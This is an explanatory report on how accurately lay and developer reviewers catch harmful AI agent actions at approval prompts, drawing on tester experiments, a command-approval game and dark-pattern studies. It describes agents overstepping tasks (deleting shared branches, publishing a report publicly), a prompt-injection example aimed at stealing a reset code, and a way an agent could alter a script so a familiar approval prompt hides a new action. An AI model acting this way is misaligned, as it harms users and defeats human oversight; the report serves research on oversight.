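# How accurately lay reviewers catch harmful AI agent actions they are asked to approve

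## What does a person decide when an agent asks for approval?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, browsing, sending messages or editing files. Programmers were early users of agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, in which 31% of developers reported using them, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026, in which 59% did. Consumer products now also offer agents for email, calendars, shopping and documents. Some agent actions are hard to undo, so many products stop before certain actions and show an approval prompt, a message asking a person, the reviewer, to allow or deny the next action. This protects people only if reviewers refuse harmful requests and allow harmless ones, and few researchers have measured how well people without specialist training do this.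 Most of the evidence comes from programmers, paid testers and technology workers.

### One approval, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small bakery tells an agent to send last year's accounts to her accountant. The agent searches her files for something that looks like last year's accounts, finds the accountant in her contacts and drafts a short message. It then proposes a tool call, which is a request for software to perform a single action with exact arguments. This call would send an email through her email program, and its arguments are the recipient's address, the subject line, the text and the attached file. The product pauses the call and shows her an approval prompt.

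Work, an assistant from the French company Mistral, gives users three choices when it asks for approval. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, "Continue" approves this one action, "Always allow" approves the same function for the rest of the session, and "Decline" cancels the action, after which Work skips the step or asks how to proceed. The page tells users to check the recipients, subject, content and destination before they click "Continue". Users can also press a stop button, but they should consider an email sent once it has reached the outside system.

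In the few seconds she is likely to spend on the request, the owner has to work out whether the address belongs to another contact with the same surname, whether the attachment is the whole accounts folder, including staff bank details, and whether she wanted to read a draft first. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of software practitioners with 18 interviews and a survey of 115, divides the judgment into what the operation will do and whether it fits the task the person handed over. A prompt can help a good deal with the first by showing the address and the file name. For the second, she has to compare the request with what she meant, and her one-line instruction is the only information the software has about that.

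"Decline" stops this email without recording whether the file was wrong or whether she never wanted the accounts sent by email at all. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. "Always allow" also approves later emails that she has not seen. The researchers also warn designers against treating a run of approvals as a settled preference, because the user may only be tired.

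### The forms that prompts take

Mistral's three buttons are one design among many. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. Several of the proposals borrow from mobile phones and offer choices such as "Always", "Once" and "Never". The commercial agents differed more than their similar-looking dialogs suggest:

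- Anthropic's Claude chatbot let the user set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked".
- ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered. The researchers found no way to switch this off or to approve in advance.
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked by default. The user could turn on an automatic reviewer, but only for all tools in the session at once.
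- Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, asked for access to a folder. Once the user had agreed, that session kept the access, and the app offered no way to take it back.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which operated a remote browser, had no permissions to set, and it opened Gmail without asking.

The last point seems to conflict with OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page that lists confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" for certain sites among the safeguards of agent mode. The researchers' tasks may never have triggered one. Their most troubling finding is that the Claude chatbot created an email draft without showing a prompt, even though "Needs approval" was selected. The call was marked in the browser's log as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times. A user who sees few prompts therefore cannot conclude that the agent has done little. More generally,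 they complain that users must choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer that users can neither inspect nor properly control.

Since that summer, products have mostly moved towards fewer prompts. OpenAI has replaced agent mode with ChatGPT Work. For connected apps, OpenAI now lists four permission levels: always ask, allow read actions, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. For websites, Work's browser asks each time by default, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, and actions with real consequences need a separate confirmation whatever the website setting. OpenAI's examples of actions ChatGPT asks users to confirm include sharing personal information, purchases and deletions.

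Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated checker, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, now handles most approvals in its coding agent by default. An October update extended that default to new sessions in most Claude apps on three paid plans. The decision returns to a person when the checker has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can still choose Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most file edits, commands and network access. Studies in which a person answers a prompt for every command describe that manual setting. Their detection rates may not carry over to settings where a checker has already allowed the routine actions and blocked many of the bad ones, because the requests that still reach a person are a different mix.

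### Actions, plans, progress and results

The bakery owner could have stepped in at other moments, by asking for a plan and approving that, watching the agent work, or checking her sent mail afterwards. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a single task in which the user describes the outcome, approves access to a website, follows progress, reviews requests for confirmation and checks the result. Researchers have studied all of these moments, and people behave differently at each.

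Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Many of those rejections are probably ordinary editing rather than vigilance against harm, since the option for rejecting a plan in Anthropic's documentation is "No, keep planning", which lets the user say what to change. Approving a plan can also settle much of what follows, because one of the approval options starts auto mode, which removes the routine prompts for individual steps.

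It therefore matters whether the agent keeps to the plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. Several assumed that the agent had done what its plan said, and checked the plan instead of the work. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning while it ran, and those who looked at logs only glanced at them. The survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues seems to contradict this, because 57% of respondents said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The two findings are compatible if "watching" mostly means paying partial attention. Only 20% of the same respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

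Checking a finished result is also a separate skill, or at least a separate habit, from reviewing an action before approving it. In that survey, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the less careful code reviewers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. These are self-reports, but the two tasks also differ in what the reviewer can see. An agent can read a file of passwords, or copy the accounts to a public link before emailing them, and the finished product will look the same. A study that asks people to find faults in a result therefore cannot measure how many of those faults they would have stopped at the prompt.

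Users can also decide beforehand by writing rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. An "ask me" rule still leaves the decision until the moment of action, because the agent must ask the user about every action the rule covers.

### Where harmful requests come from

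Most harmful requests can arise without anyone intending harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might propose a harmful action. The agent may be overeager and go further toward the user's goal than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. Text it reads may misdirect it. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own.

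Anthropic gives everyday examples of the first two. An engineer asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning side copies of a code project, and it prepared to delete copies on the shared server when the engineer may have meant only those on one machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to a colleague. In a third case, from the auto mode announcement, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An agent handling the bakery's accounts could make any of these mistakes.

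In prompt injection, text in a web page, file or message diverts the agent from the user's task to someone else's. The help page for OpenAI's former agent mode gives a hypothetical example in which a user wants a restaurant for a group dinner. While searching, the agent finds a malicious comment containing instructions to get a password reset code from the user's email and send it to a stranger's website.

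The approval prompt seldom shows why the agent proposed a harmful action. An email to the wrong address looks the same whether the agent confused two contacts or followed instructions planted in a comment, and the reviewer should refuse it either way. Some requests are even harder to judge because they look permitted on their own and break the user's instructions only when combined with earlier steps.

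Some requests are wrong only because the user would not want the action. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a traveller who would rather type in a departure city than have the agent infer it from the phone's location. Another traveller would welcome the help. To score people's answers, an experimenter therefore has to establish beforehand what the user wanted, which is easier for a command that wipes a disk than for a data-sharing request. Yet departures from the user's wishes seem to be the usual case. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, 65% chose a misunderstood task or wrong direction, 51% chose changes beyond what they had requested, and 34% chose a risky or destructive command. The survey did not count how often each happened.

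### Who counts as lay

A lay reviewer has no specialist training in what they are asked to judge, so the same person can be a lay reviewer for one approval request and an expert for the next. A bakery owner asked to approve an email will notice if the attachment has the wrong year's figures. If the agent instead asks to run a shell command that compresses a folder and deletes the original files, she may recognise only the folder's name. A programmer asked to approve a tax form can understand the tool call but can't tell whether the form is the right one.

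OpenAI's help page said that agent mode did not require technical skills. However, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), argues that an approver has to assess each decision point "as a task expert" while also using the agent to get something done. It adds that experts over-rely on AI just outside their own field, such as when an experienced developer has an agent write code in an unfamiliar language.

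It is uncertain how far results from developers apply to lay people. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the difficulties their experienced interviewees had to be worse for people who understand agents less well. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and knowing about the risks does not reliably make people more careful. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Wu, Yang and colleagues studied data sharing with 205 people from Prolific, an online panel, who are closer to the general public. These participants sometimes granted access they should have withheld and sometimes withheld access the task needed.

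### Four outcomes and two rates

Reviewers can approve harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, so counting only the harmful requests they stop misses the second kind of error. Each request is harmful or harmless, and the reviewer approves or refuses it, which gives four outcomes. The table shows invented counts for three reviewers who each answer the same 200 requests, 20 of them harmful.

| | Attentive reviewer | Refuses everything | Approves everything |
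|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Harmful, approved | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Harmless, approved | 171 | 0 | 180 |
| Harmless, refused | 9 | 180 | 0 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| False denial rate | 5% | 100% | 0% |

The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses. The attentive reviewer refuses 12 out of 20, or 60%. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer approves, here the other 40%. The false denial rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses, here 9 out of 180, or 5%. In work on automated checkers, the unsafe approval rate is called the false negative rate, and the false denial rate is called the false positive rate.

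A reviewer who refuses every request has a perfect detection rate but also blocks harmless actions, such as sending the accounts to the accountant. The owner could get the same protection by switching the agent off. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each request would, on average, stop half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. A reviewer is useful to the extent that the detection rate exceeds the false denial rate. Psychologists therefore distinguish between the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart (sensitivity) and a general tendency to say yes or no (response bias).

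Overall accuracy barely distinguishes the two reviewers. The attentive reviewer answers 183 of the 200 requests correctly (91.5%) and the one who approves everything answers 180 correctly (90%), although the first stops twelve harmful actions and the second stops none. Harmful requests are probably rarer than one in ten in ordinary use, and below about 8% the reviewer who approves everything scores higher. If 5% of requests were harmful, the attentive reviewer, with the same detection and false denial rates, would answer about 93% correctly and the one who approves everything 95%.

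The 97% approval rate in Claude Code does not show how many harmful requests got through. Users would produce the same rate if 3% of requests were harmful and they refused exactly those, or if they refused 3% at random and so stopped only 3% of the harmful ones. Anthropic thinks that most of its prompts concern safe, routine commands and that many users approve by reflex, and both may well be true. To measure how many harmful requests get through, somebody has to know which requests are harmful before the reviewer answers.

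## How often do people stop a dangerous command during ordinary work?

The most direct evidence is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, in its announcement making its automated checker the default in Claude Code. Paid testers refused a dangerous command about one time in seven. There are good reasons to doubt that this rate holds exactly for people at work, but only some suggest that the true rate is higher.

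### One swapped prompt

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment made only for the study, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

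Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command and 910 approved it, a detection rate of 13.6%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from about 11.6% to 15.8%. The interval does not account for the possibility that people behave differently in a study than at work.

Anthropic itself described the commands as "clearly dangerous", and the announcement does not include them. The automated checker judged the same commands and blocked 89% of them. Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands it blocked (14.6%), so excluding the commands it allowed hardly changes the testers' refusal rate. This only weakly confirms that the commands were dangerous, because the checker is also Anthropic's.

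Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show whether every tester would catch about one in seven or whether one tester in seven reads every prompt and the others read none. The difference matters if an agent goes wrong repeatedly. If every tester had an independent 13.6% chance of stopping each dangerous command, about 77% of them would stop at least one out of ten. If the testers instead divide into readers and non-readers, only about 14% would.

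### The fall in longer sessions

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw at most one dangerous command, so these percentages come from different people and do not show how any one person's attention changed. The comparison is fair if the dangerous command appeared at a random point, but Anthropic does not explain how that point was chosen. Careless testers may also have clicked through more prompts in the same time. The late group would then have included more careless testers from the start, which would account for part of the fall.

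The announcement doesn't give group sizes. If the rate never exceeded 17% at any stage, the late group was at most about 28% of all testers, or 300 people, because a larger group would have pulled the overall rate below 13.6%. It may have been much smaller. If it had 100 testers, the confidence interval for the 5% rate would be about 2% to 11%, still below 17%. The rate probably did fall, but the 5% figure is imprecise.

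Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. If everyone had done as well as the early group, 17% of testers would have stopped it instead of 13.6%, so fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the misses. Testers may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, or they may never have thought of the prompts as part of their job. In either case, shorter sessions would not have helped much.

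Fifty prompts is also not an extreme number for someone who approves actions by hand. The August announcement mentions dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. A programmer who stays in Manual mode could spend much of the working day in the range where the testers did worst, unless breaks restore attention, which the experiment did not test.

### What approval rates in real use add

People approved 97% of permission prompts in real use of Claude Code, up from the 93% that Anthropic gave in March 2026. Anthropic was already describing "approval fatigue" then, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The mix of prompts may have changed between the two counts, so the rise may not mean that people have become more careless.

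Approval rates are an especially poor measure of detection when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they want the agent to work differently. A reviewer who caught 90% of the harmful requests would approve 96.9% of all requests. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of them, like the testers, would approve 97.0%. The second reviewer would approve more than eight times as many harmful requests, yet the approval rates would differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The 97% approval rate is therefore as consistent with excellent reviewing as it is with the experiment's results.

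Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything they are shown, even if many of those rejections are ordinary editing. This suggests that people engage more when they expect to have an opinion about the answer, but it is poor evidence that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

Better evidence that harmful actions get past people in real work comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. The harm happened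 even though these users had something to lose. The 6.3% is a share of flagged sessions rather than of requests, and there is no count of the dangerous requests that users refused, so it doesn't show how often users approve dangerous requests. Users also choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of them had a very broad rule, with 5% of users allowing any shell command and another 43% allowing any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts users still saw. Every tester in the experiment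 at least had the chance to refuse, so they had more protection than these users.

### Which way the figure could be wrong

Testers who noticed the dangerous command could reasonably have approved it, because none of their own files were at risk and the worst outcome was a broken test environment. The vendor recorded only the answer, so testers who noticed the danger but approved the command anyway count the same as those who never read the prompt. This probably makes the detection rate lower than it would be for the same people on their own computers. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed said their decisions depended on the risk of the action and the environment the agent was running in, and that they were stricter about destructive actions, privileged access and sensitive data. Such people would be expected to be less careful in a throwaway environment.

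The survey by Wu and colleagues makes it hard to assume that higher stakes would make people review actions more carefully. In the survey, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action covered. These are self-reports, however, and the developers may have been thinking of routine actions far from the dangerous parts of their systems.

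In the same survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share for any single type ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for reaching the internet or connected tools. As a rough comparison, if only people who admit to such habits missed dangerous commands, the testers should have caught far more than 13.6%. Developers may overestimate their care, or they may be more careful at work than the testers were in the study. They may also review a command closely and still not see the danger. The two studies don't show which of these explains the gap.

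The testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have raised or lowered the figure. People usually take more care when they know someone is assessing them, which would raise it. But these testers had to guess what was being assessed, and in a coding study they would probably have guessed the code. Concentrating on the code, and not wanting to delay the agent, would lower the figure.

The test was probably easier than real work. Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands, which did not have to follow from what the agent had been doing because Anthropic swapped only the displayed text. Real mistakes often look like the next step of the task. For example, one agent prepared to delete shared copies of code when the engineer may have meant only local ones. Testers who missed a blatant command would presumably have missed many mistakes like this too.

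Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people stop few dangerous commands. It was justifying a product change, and the announcement promotes the checker to businesses partly by saying that its users ship about 25% more code changes. An outside vendor recorded the answers, and there is no particular reason to doubt the count. The company's interest could have had more influence on the choice of commands, the length of the sessions and the decision to publish, and any such influence would lower the published rate.

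Without the false denial rate, the 13.6% is hard to interpret, even if it is accurate. If the testers refused about 3% of harmless prompts, as Claude Code users seem to, they refused dangerous commands roughly four and a half times as often, so at least some of them were reading the prompts. If they refused about 14% of harmless prompts too, they could not tell the two apart. The sessions contained plenty of ordinary prompts, so the vendor may well have the data to calculate the rate.

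Programmers working on their own machines probably refuse somewhat more than 13.6% of equally blatant commands. But having something at stake would have to almost quadruple that rate for them to refuse half. When commands are less obvious, they could easily refuse a smaller share than the testers did.

The announcement appears to be the only account of the experiment, which no one seems to have replicated as of December 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), discussing the announcement on his blog the day after it appeared, agreed that asking people to approve actions every few steps does not lead to safe behaviour. He asked for more independent confirmation of the announcement's claims about prompt injection, but not of the tester study.

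### Who the testers were, and what follows for less technical people

The announcement calls the participants "paid professional testers" in its text and "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison transcribed. Both descriptions could fit programmers from a research panel, and the first could also mean people who test software for a living. Neither gives their experience, their country or whether they had used Claude Code before. Since the vendor recruited them for a coding study, most could presumably read a shell command, so they were probably not lay reviewers of the commands they saw.

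Someone who cannot read the command might catch fewer dangerous commands than the testers did, or more. The bakery owner who recognises only a folder's name cannot tell that the rest of the line would wipe it. But she may also be uneasy about text she does not understand and refuse more commands, including harmless ones. Her detection rate could then exceed 13.6% even if she could not pick out the dangerous commands, and she would probably soon give up on the agent or the prompts. So the testers' figure is not strictly an upper limit for lay people, but it gives little reason to expect them to be better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones.

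People outside software can do much better when the request is in plain language and judging it is their whole task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 US residents who worked outside the software industry approved or denied every action in an agent's simulated day of email, calendar and travel errands. The tasks required 11 of the 18 actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them. Participants blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each action.

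The participants, like the testers, had nothing of their own at stake, so that alone does not explain why the testers' detection rate was lower. Other differences made bad requests easier for the participants to catch. Each prompt described the action in ordinary words, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Almost four in ten requests were ones to refuse, whereas each tester met a single dangerous command in a whole session, and there were only 18 prompts. The participants also had no other work to do, and they had just answered eight questions about what they would want an assistant to do without asking, which may have made them more alert. One difference made them less likely to refuse, because a lounge pass is a much milder problem than a destructive command and some people may have wanted one.

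The study cannot show which of these differences mattered most. Lay people may refuse more than half of the unwanted actions when they supervise a short series of plainly worded ones and do nothing else. If they are busy with something else and one dangerous request appears among dozens of routine ones, they will probably approve it more often than not. The second estimate is extrapolated from the testers, because no published experiment seems to have put lay people in the same position.

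## Which harmful actions do reviewers miss most often?

Anthropic's testers each saw a single, clearly dangerous command, so their results cannot show whether people catch some kinds of harm more reliably than others. The best comparisons come from a browser game about a coding agent, an experiment with manipulative web pages and a survey about sharing personal data. The settings differ so much that comparing miss rates between studies is of little use. Comparisons within each study are more useful, and their results are mostly consistent.

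### Dangerous commands in a one-minute game

In May 2026 Alex Wauters released a free online game in which the player has 60 seconds to approve or deny an AI coding agent's commands. Some commands are routine, and others would destroy files or send secrets to a stranger. By August people had played more than 40,000 times and made 409,000 decisions, about ten per game. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026, scalex.dev) reports how often players approved each kind of harmful command.

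| Kind of command | Examples | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Wiping the whole disk; opening every file to every user | 11.7% |
| Persistent change | Secretly scheduling a program to run again and again | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running foreign code | Contacting an unknown server; installing a package whose name imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
| Reading credentials | Displaying the file that holds the keys to a cloud account | 35.0% |

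Players missed attempts to read credentials three times as often as obviously destructive commands. Wiping a disk would be alarming in any project, but agents routinely read files, and the same command displays a file of keys or a file of instructions. Only the file's name differs, so the player has to know what a file with that name usually contains.

The 88% detection rate for destructive commands is less impressive because players also refused harmless commands. They blocked 45% of requests to delete a project's build output, which programmers routinely clear before building again, and 43% of requests to stop whatever program was using a particular network port. Some of the players who stopped the disk from being wiped were probably refusing anything that looked like a deletion. That can be sensible when information is missing, and one player said he refused deletions because the game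 did not show which folder the agent was in.

Wauters gives false denial rates for only a few safe commands, which he chose because players often blocked them, so the overall rate was presumably lower. Some players still blocked many safe commands. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of cases, but they did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands in only 20.8%. So in about four in ten of the cases where players caught every threat, they also blocked more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% of players approved everything.

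The game probably made detection look better than it would be at work. Players chose to take part, and many came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They also knew what to look for, since the page that introduces the game, *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* (2026), describes the player as the last line of defence and the game as a test of how well they can tell dangerous commands from benign ones. Anyone could play again after learning some of the answers. A wrong answer froze the game for a couple of seconds, so careless players saw fewer commands and contributed less to the rates above. The mix of commands, about a third of which were threats, probably also made detection look better.

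Anthropic's testers approved 86% of their dangerous commands, while the game's players approved 12% of the obviously destructive ones. That gap is larger than the gap between any two of the game's four categories. The game can show what people overlook while looking for threats, but someone who is not reading the prompts may miss every kind of command about equally often.

Players also disagreed with some of the game's answers. The game treats displaying one command-line settings file as a threat because many programmers store passwords there, and 45.9% of players approved it. In *Continue? Y/N* (2026), the Hacker News discussion that Wauters opened under the name Wirbelwind, one player objected that he publishes his own copy of that file. Another did not see why listing the file names in his documents folder was a security problem. Wauters accepts that displaying the settings file is harmless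 for some people and a leak for others, depending on a setup that the agent cannot see.

The same problem affects the harmless commands. Players blocked 59% of requests to fetch software packages from a company's internal address. In the forum discussion, a player argued that an instruction to change the package source was itself a warning sign, and Wauters agreed to reclassify the command as a persistent change. His August figures still list it as benign. Some of the errors in the game are therefore differences of opinion, probably most often for commands that only read files.

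### A malicious script behind a familiar name

Of the 37 threats in the game, players most often missed the command "npm run analyze", which they approved 64.7% of the time. The program npm manages JavaScript projects, and "npm run" followed by a name runs the script the project has stored under that name. A script called "analyze" would normally measure the size of the finished code. In the game, the script ran a real measuring program, then used a second program to send the output to an outside address.

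The game printed this script in the agent's history, just above the approval prompt, but about two thirds of decisions were wrong. Wauters concludes that players may not have read the history closely. Some may have read it and seen nothing wrong, because the outside address looked like that of a reporting service for this kind of analysis.

Two other malicious scripts had equally ordinary names, "setup" and "deploy", and players missed them 48.0% and 44.9% of the time. Players approved 52.5% of 9,482 requests to run the three scripts, compared with 28.4% for the game's other attempts to send data out. The familiar names may not explain the whole difference, since the scripts also took more reading than a command that openly contacts an unknown server. The ranking of categories also looks fragile, because without these three scripts, sending data out would have a clearly lower miss rate than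 reading credentials.

Players refused the malicious "analyze" script 35% of the time and the harmless deletion of build output 45% of the time, so they did worse than chance at telling which of the two to block. The script's name suggested a routine task, while the deletion used a command known for being dangerous.

Even a reviewer who read the history carefully could have approved something harmful. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that an agent that is allowed to edit files without asking can change the stored script, or another file the script uses, and then ask permission to run a command the user has approved many times. The text of the request stays the same, so the reviewer would have to inspect every file the agent had changed since the last run, which few people would do for a routine build. The participant proposed asking for permission when the running program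 tries to do something new, such as reading the browser's stored cookies.

People who do not program face similar requests whenever software stores several steps under one name. Suppose the bakery owner's accounting program has a saved routine called "Send monthly report", and an agent has added a recipient to it. The approval prompt for the routine would look the same as last month's. The game did not test lay people on such requests, and its players at least knew that a script's name does not determine what it does.

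### Manipulative web pages, alone and with an agent

Studies of shopping and subscribing come closer to the lay reviewer's situation, because these tasks need no specialist training. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 2025) built 16 web pages, each with one "dark pattern", a design that steers people towards something they would not otherwise choose. Twenty-two adults, nearly all with a university degree, did eight of the tasks themselves. For the other eight, they watched a recording of Operator, a browser agent OpenAI offered at the time. Letting the recording run counted as approval and skipping it as refusal. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

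The table gives seven of the sixteen designs, with the share of participants who avoided each.

| What the page did | Alone | Overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Showed a countdown timer beside a product | 100% | 100% |
| Slipped an extra product into the cart | 70.0% | 100% |
| Worded a consent box so confusingly that people misread it | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Ticked a box for sharing data with advertisers in advance (bad default) | 33.3% | 80.0% |
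| Announced above the button that subscribing meant sharing personal data (forced disclosure) | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Buried a data-sharing clause deep in the terms (hidden information) | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Blocked a comment until the user opened an account (forced registration) | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Participants working alone all resisted the countdown timer and got past a button that tried to shame them into keeping a subscription, but only two in ten dealt with the buried clause. Visible pressure seems to work badly, while designs that ask for nothing unusual or hide the important fact work well. Participants said they skimmed for anything that stood out, and several who missed the buried clause had looked over the page and found nothing that did.

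*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) inserted manipulative designs into real shopping sites and found a similar pattern. Its 29 participants, all frequent online shoppers and mostly young, worked without an agent. They avoided hidden information 17.6% of the time, preselected options 44.1% and confusing wording 46.7%. They avoided shaming, fake popularity and misleadingly prominent buttons between 85% and 100% of the time. Most participants thought the inserted designs were part of the site. One described clicking the second option by reflex, which works on many pop-ups but doesn't untick a preselected box.

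The two studies' results on forced actions differ because only one gave participants a way to continue without complying. On one of the pages that Guo and colleagues altered, a message urged people to download an app but left a less obvious way to continue in the browser. Participants avoided designs of this kind 91.7% of the time. In the registration and disclosure tasks that Tang and colleagues set, participants could avoid the design only by abandoning the task. Someone who noticed the demand for an account and did not mind opening one still counted as a failure. One participant correctly said that some sites require an account for posting, and the data he was giving in the experiment were fictional. The table's rows for the registration and disclosure tasks therefore partly measure whether people would give up a task over privacy.

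### How much did overseeing the agent help?

In Tang and colleagues' table, participants avoided the designs more often when supervising the agent than when working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. Tang and colleagues write that participants did better in 14 tasks, but in the four ties everyone had already avoided the design alone, so no improvement was possible. Averaged over all 16 tasks, avoidance rose from 72% to about 85%.

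Each percentage comes from only ten to twelve people. The fall for forced registration, from 40.0% (four people out of ten) to 25.0% (three out of twelve), could easily be chance. The largest gain, for the pre-ticked box, was from four people out of twelve to eight out of ten. If oversight had no effect, a gap that wide would still appear in any one row about 4% of the time, so finding one among sixteen rows would not be surprising.

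Much of the gain also came from the agent. The researchers had first run Operator without a person, and it avoided 11 of the 16 designs. For example, it ignored the countdown timer and did not buy the extra product. On those 11 tasks, a participant who ignored the recording and let it run would normally have avoided the design. The average avoidance rate on these tasks was 90% for people working alone and 98% for people overseeing the agent.

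For the other five designs (the last five rows of the table), Operator stopped and asked the user what to do, so the person's answer mattered. The percentages convert to 18 successes in 55 attempts when participants worked alone and 29 in 55 when they oversaw the agent, a rise from 33% to 53%. That is a real improvement if it holds up in a larger sample, but nearly half of the manipulations still went undetected even with a cautious agent. The agent's caution may also explain part of the rise, because participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it.

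Participants' explanations fit this reading. The researchers sorted people's reasons for avoiding a design while overseeing the agent. Seventeen were that the person had not noticed the design, because the recording moved quickly or the view was small, and nine were that the person disagreed with the agent's choice and wanted to correct it. Participants also skipped recordings when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and the skip counted as a success whether or not they had spotted the manipulation. Every page contained manipulation, so the experiment has no false denial rate, and participants might have skipped just as many honest pages.

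Watching the agent seems to have narrowed what people looked at. Four participants said they paid attention only to the product the agent had selected and overlooked manipulative claims attached to the others. Two inspected only the page the agent had opened. Another said the agent had picked a product for her and she "did not even see other ones". Eight people said they missed things because they were switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, which the screen showed side by side. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which took up attention they might have given to the page.

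The researchers call this attentional tunnelling. The explanation is plausible and the interviews support it, but the numerical evidence is weak. Participants reported seeing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of the tasks they did alone, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that avoids a manipulative product also leaves its supervisor with less to notice, so some of the lost awareness may have been harmless.

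A less cautious agent would leave more for the person to catch. In *DECEPTICON*, the collection of 700 web tasks described in *How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents*, dark patterns steered agents to a bad outcome in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Someone overseeing one of those agents would need to stop errors that the agent had already made and would repeat, while having the narrowed view that Tang's participants described. The 85% average is therefore weak evidence about agents in general, and Operator is no longer a current product.

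### Data that the task did not need

Agents can also do harm by sharing information, and to catch this a reviewer has to judge what the task requires. In the data-sharing study by Wu, Yang and colleagues, each of the 205 participants answered 20 questions about which data an imaginary assistant could share with a tool. A travel booking tool, for example, might request a name, a destination and a passport number. In five of the questions, the researchers added data that the tool did not need. Participants could allow or refuse each item, either once or permanently.

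The participants had also said which data they thought the assistant would need. How often they allowed sharing depended heavily on their answers, as the table shows.

| | Person thought the data necessary | Person thought the data unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed the data | 89% | 67% |
| Tool did not need the data | 78% | 38% |

The lower row gives the unsafe approval rates. The combined rate must lie between 38% and 78%, but it can't be calculated exactly because the researchers do not report how many answers fell in each column. People who believed a tool needed the data refused it 22% of the time when they were wrong (the detection rate) and 11% of the time when they were right (the false denial rate), so they barely distinguished between unnecessary and necessary data. People who thought the data unnecessary refused 62% of the items the tool could do without, but also 33% of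 those it needed.

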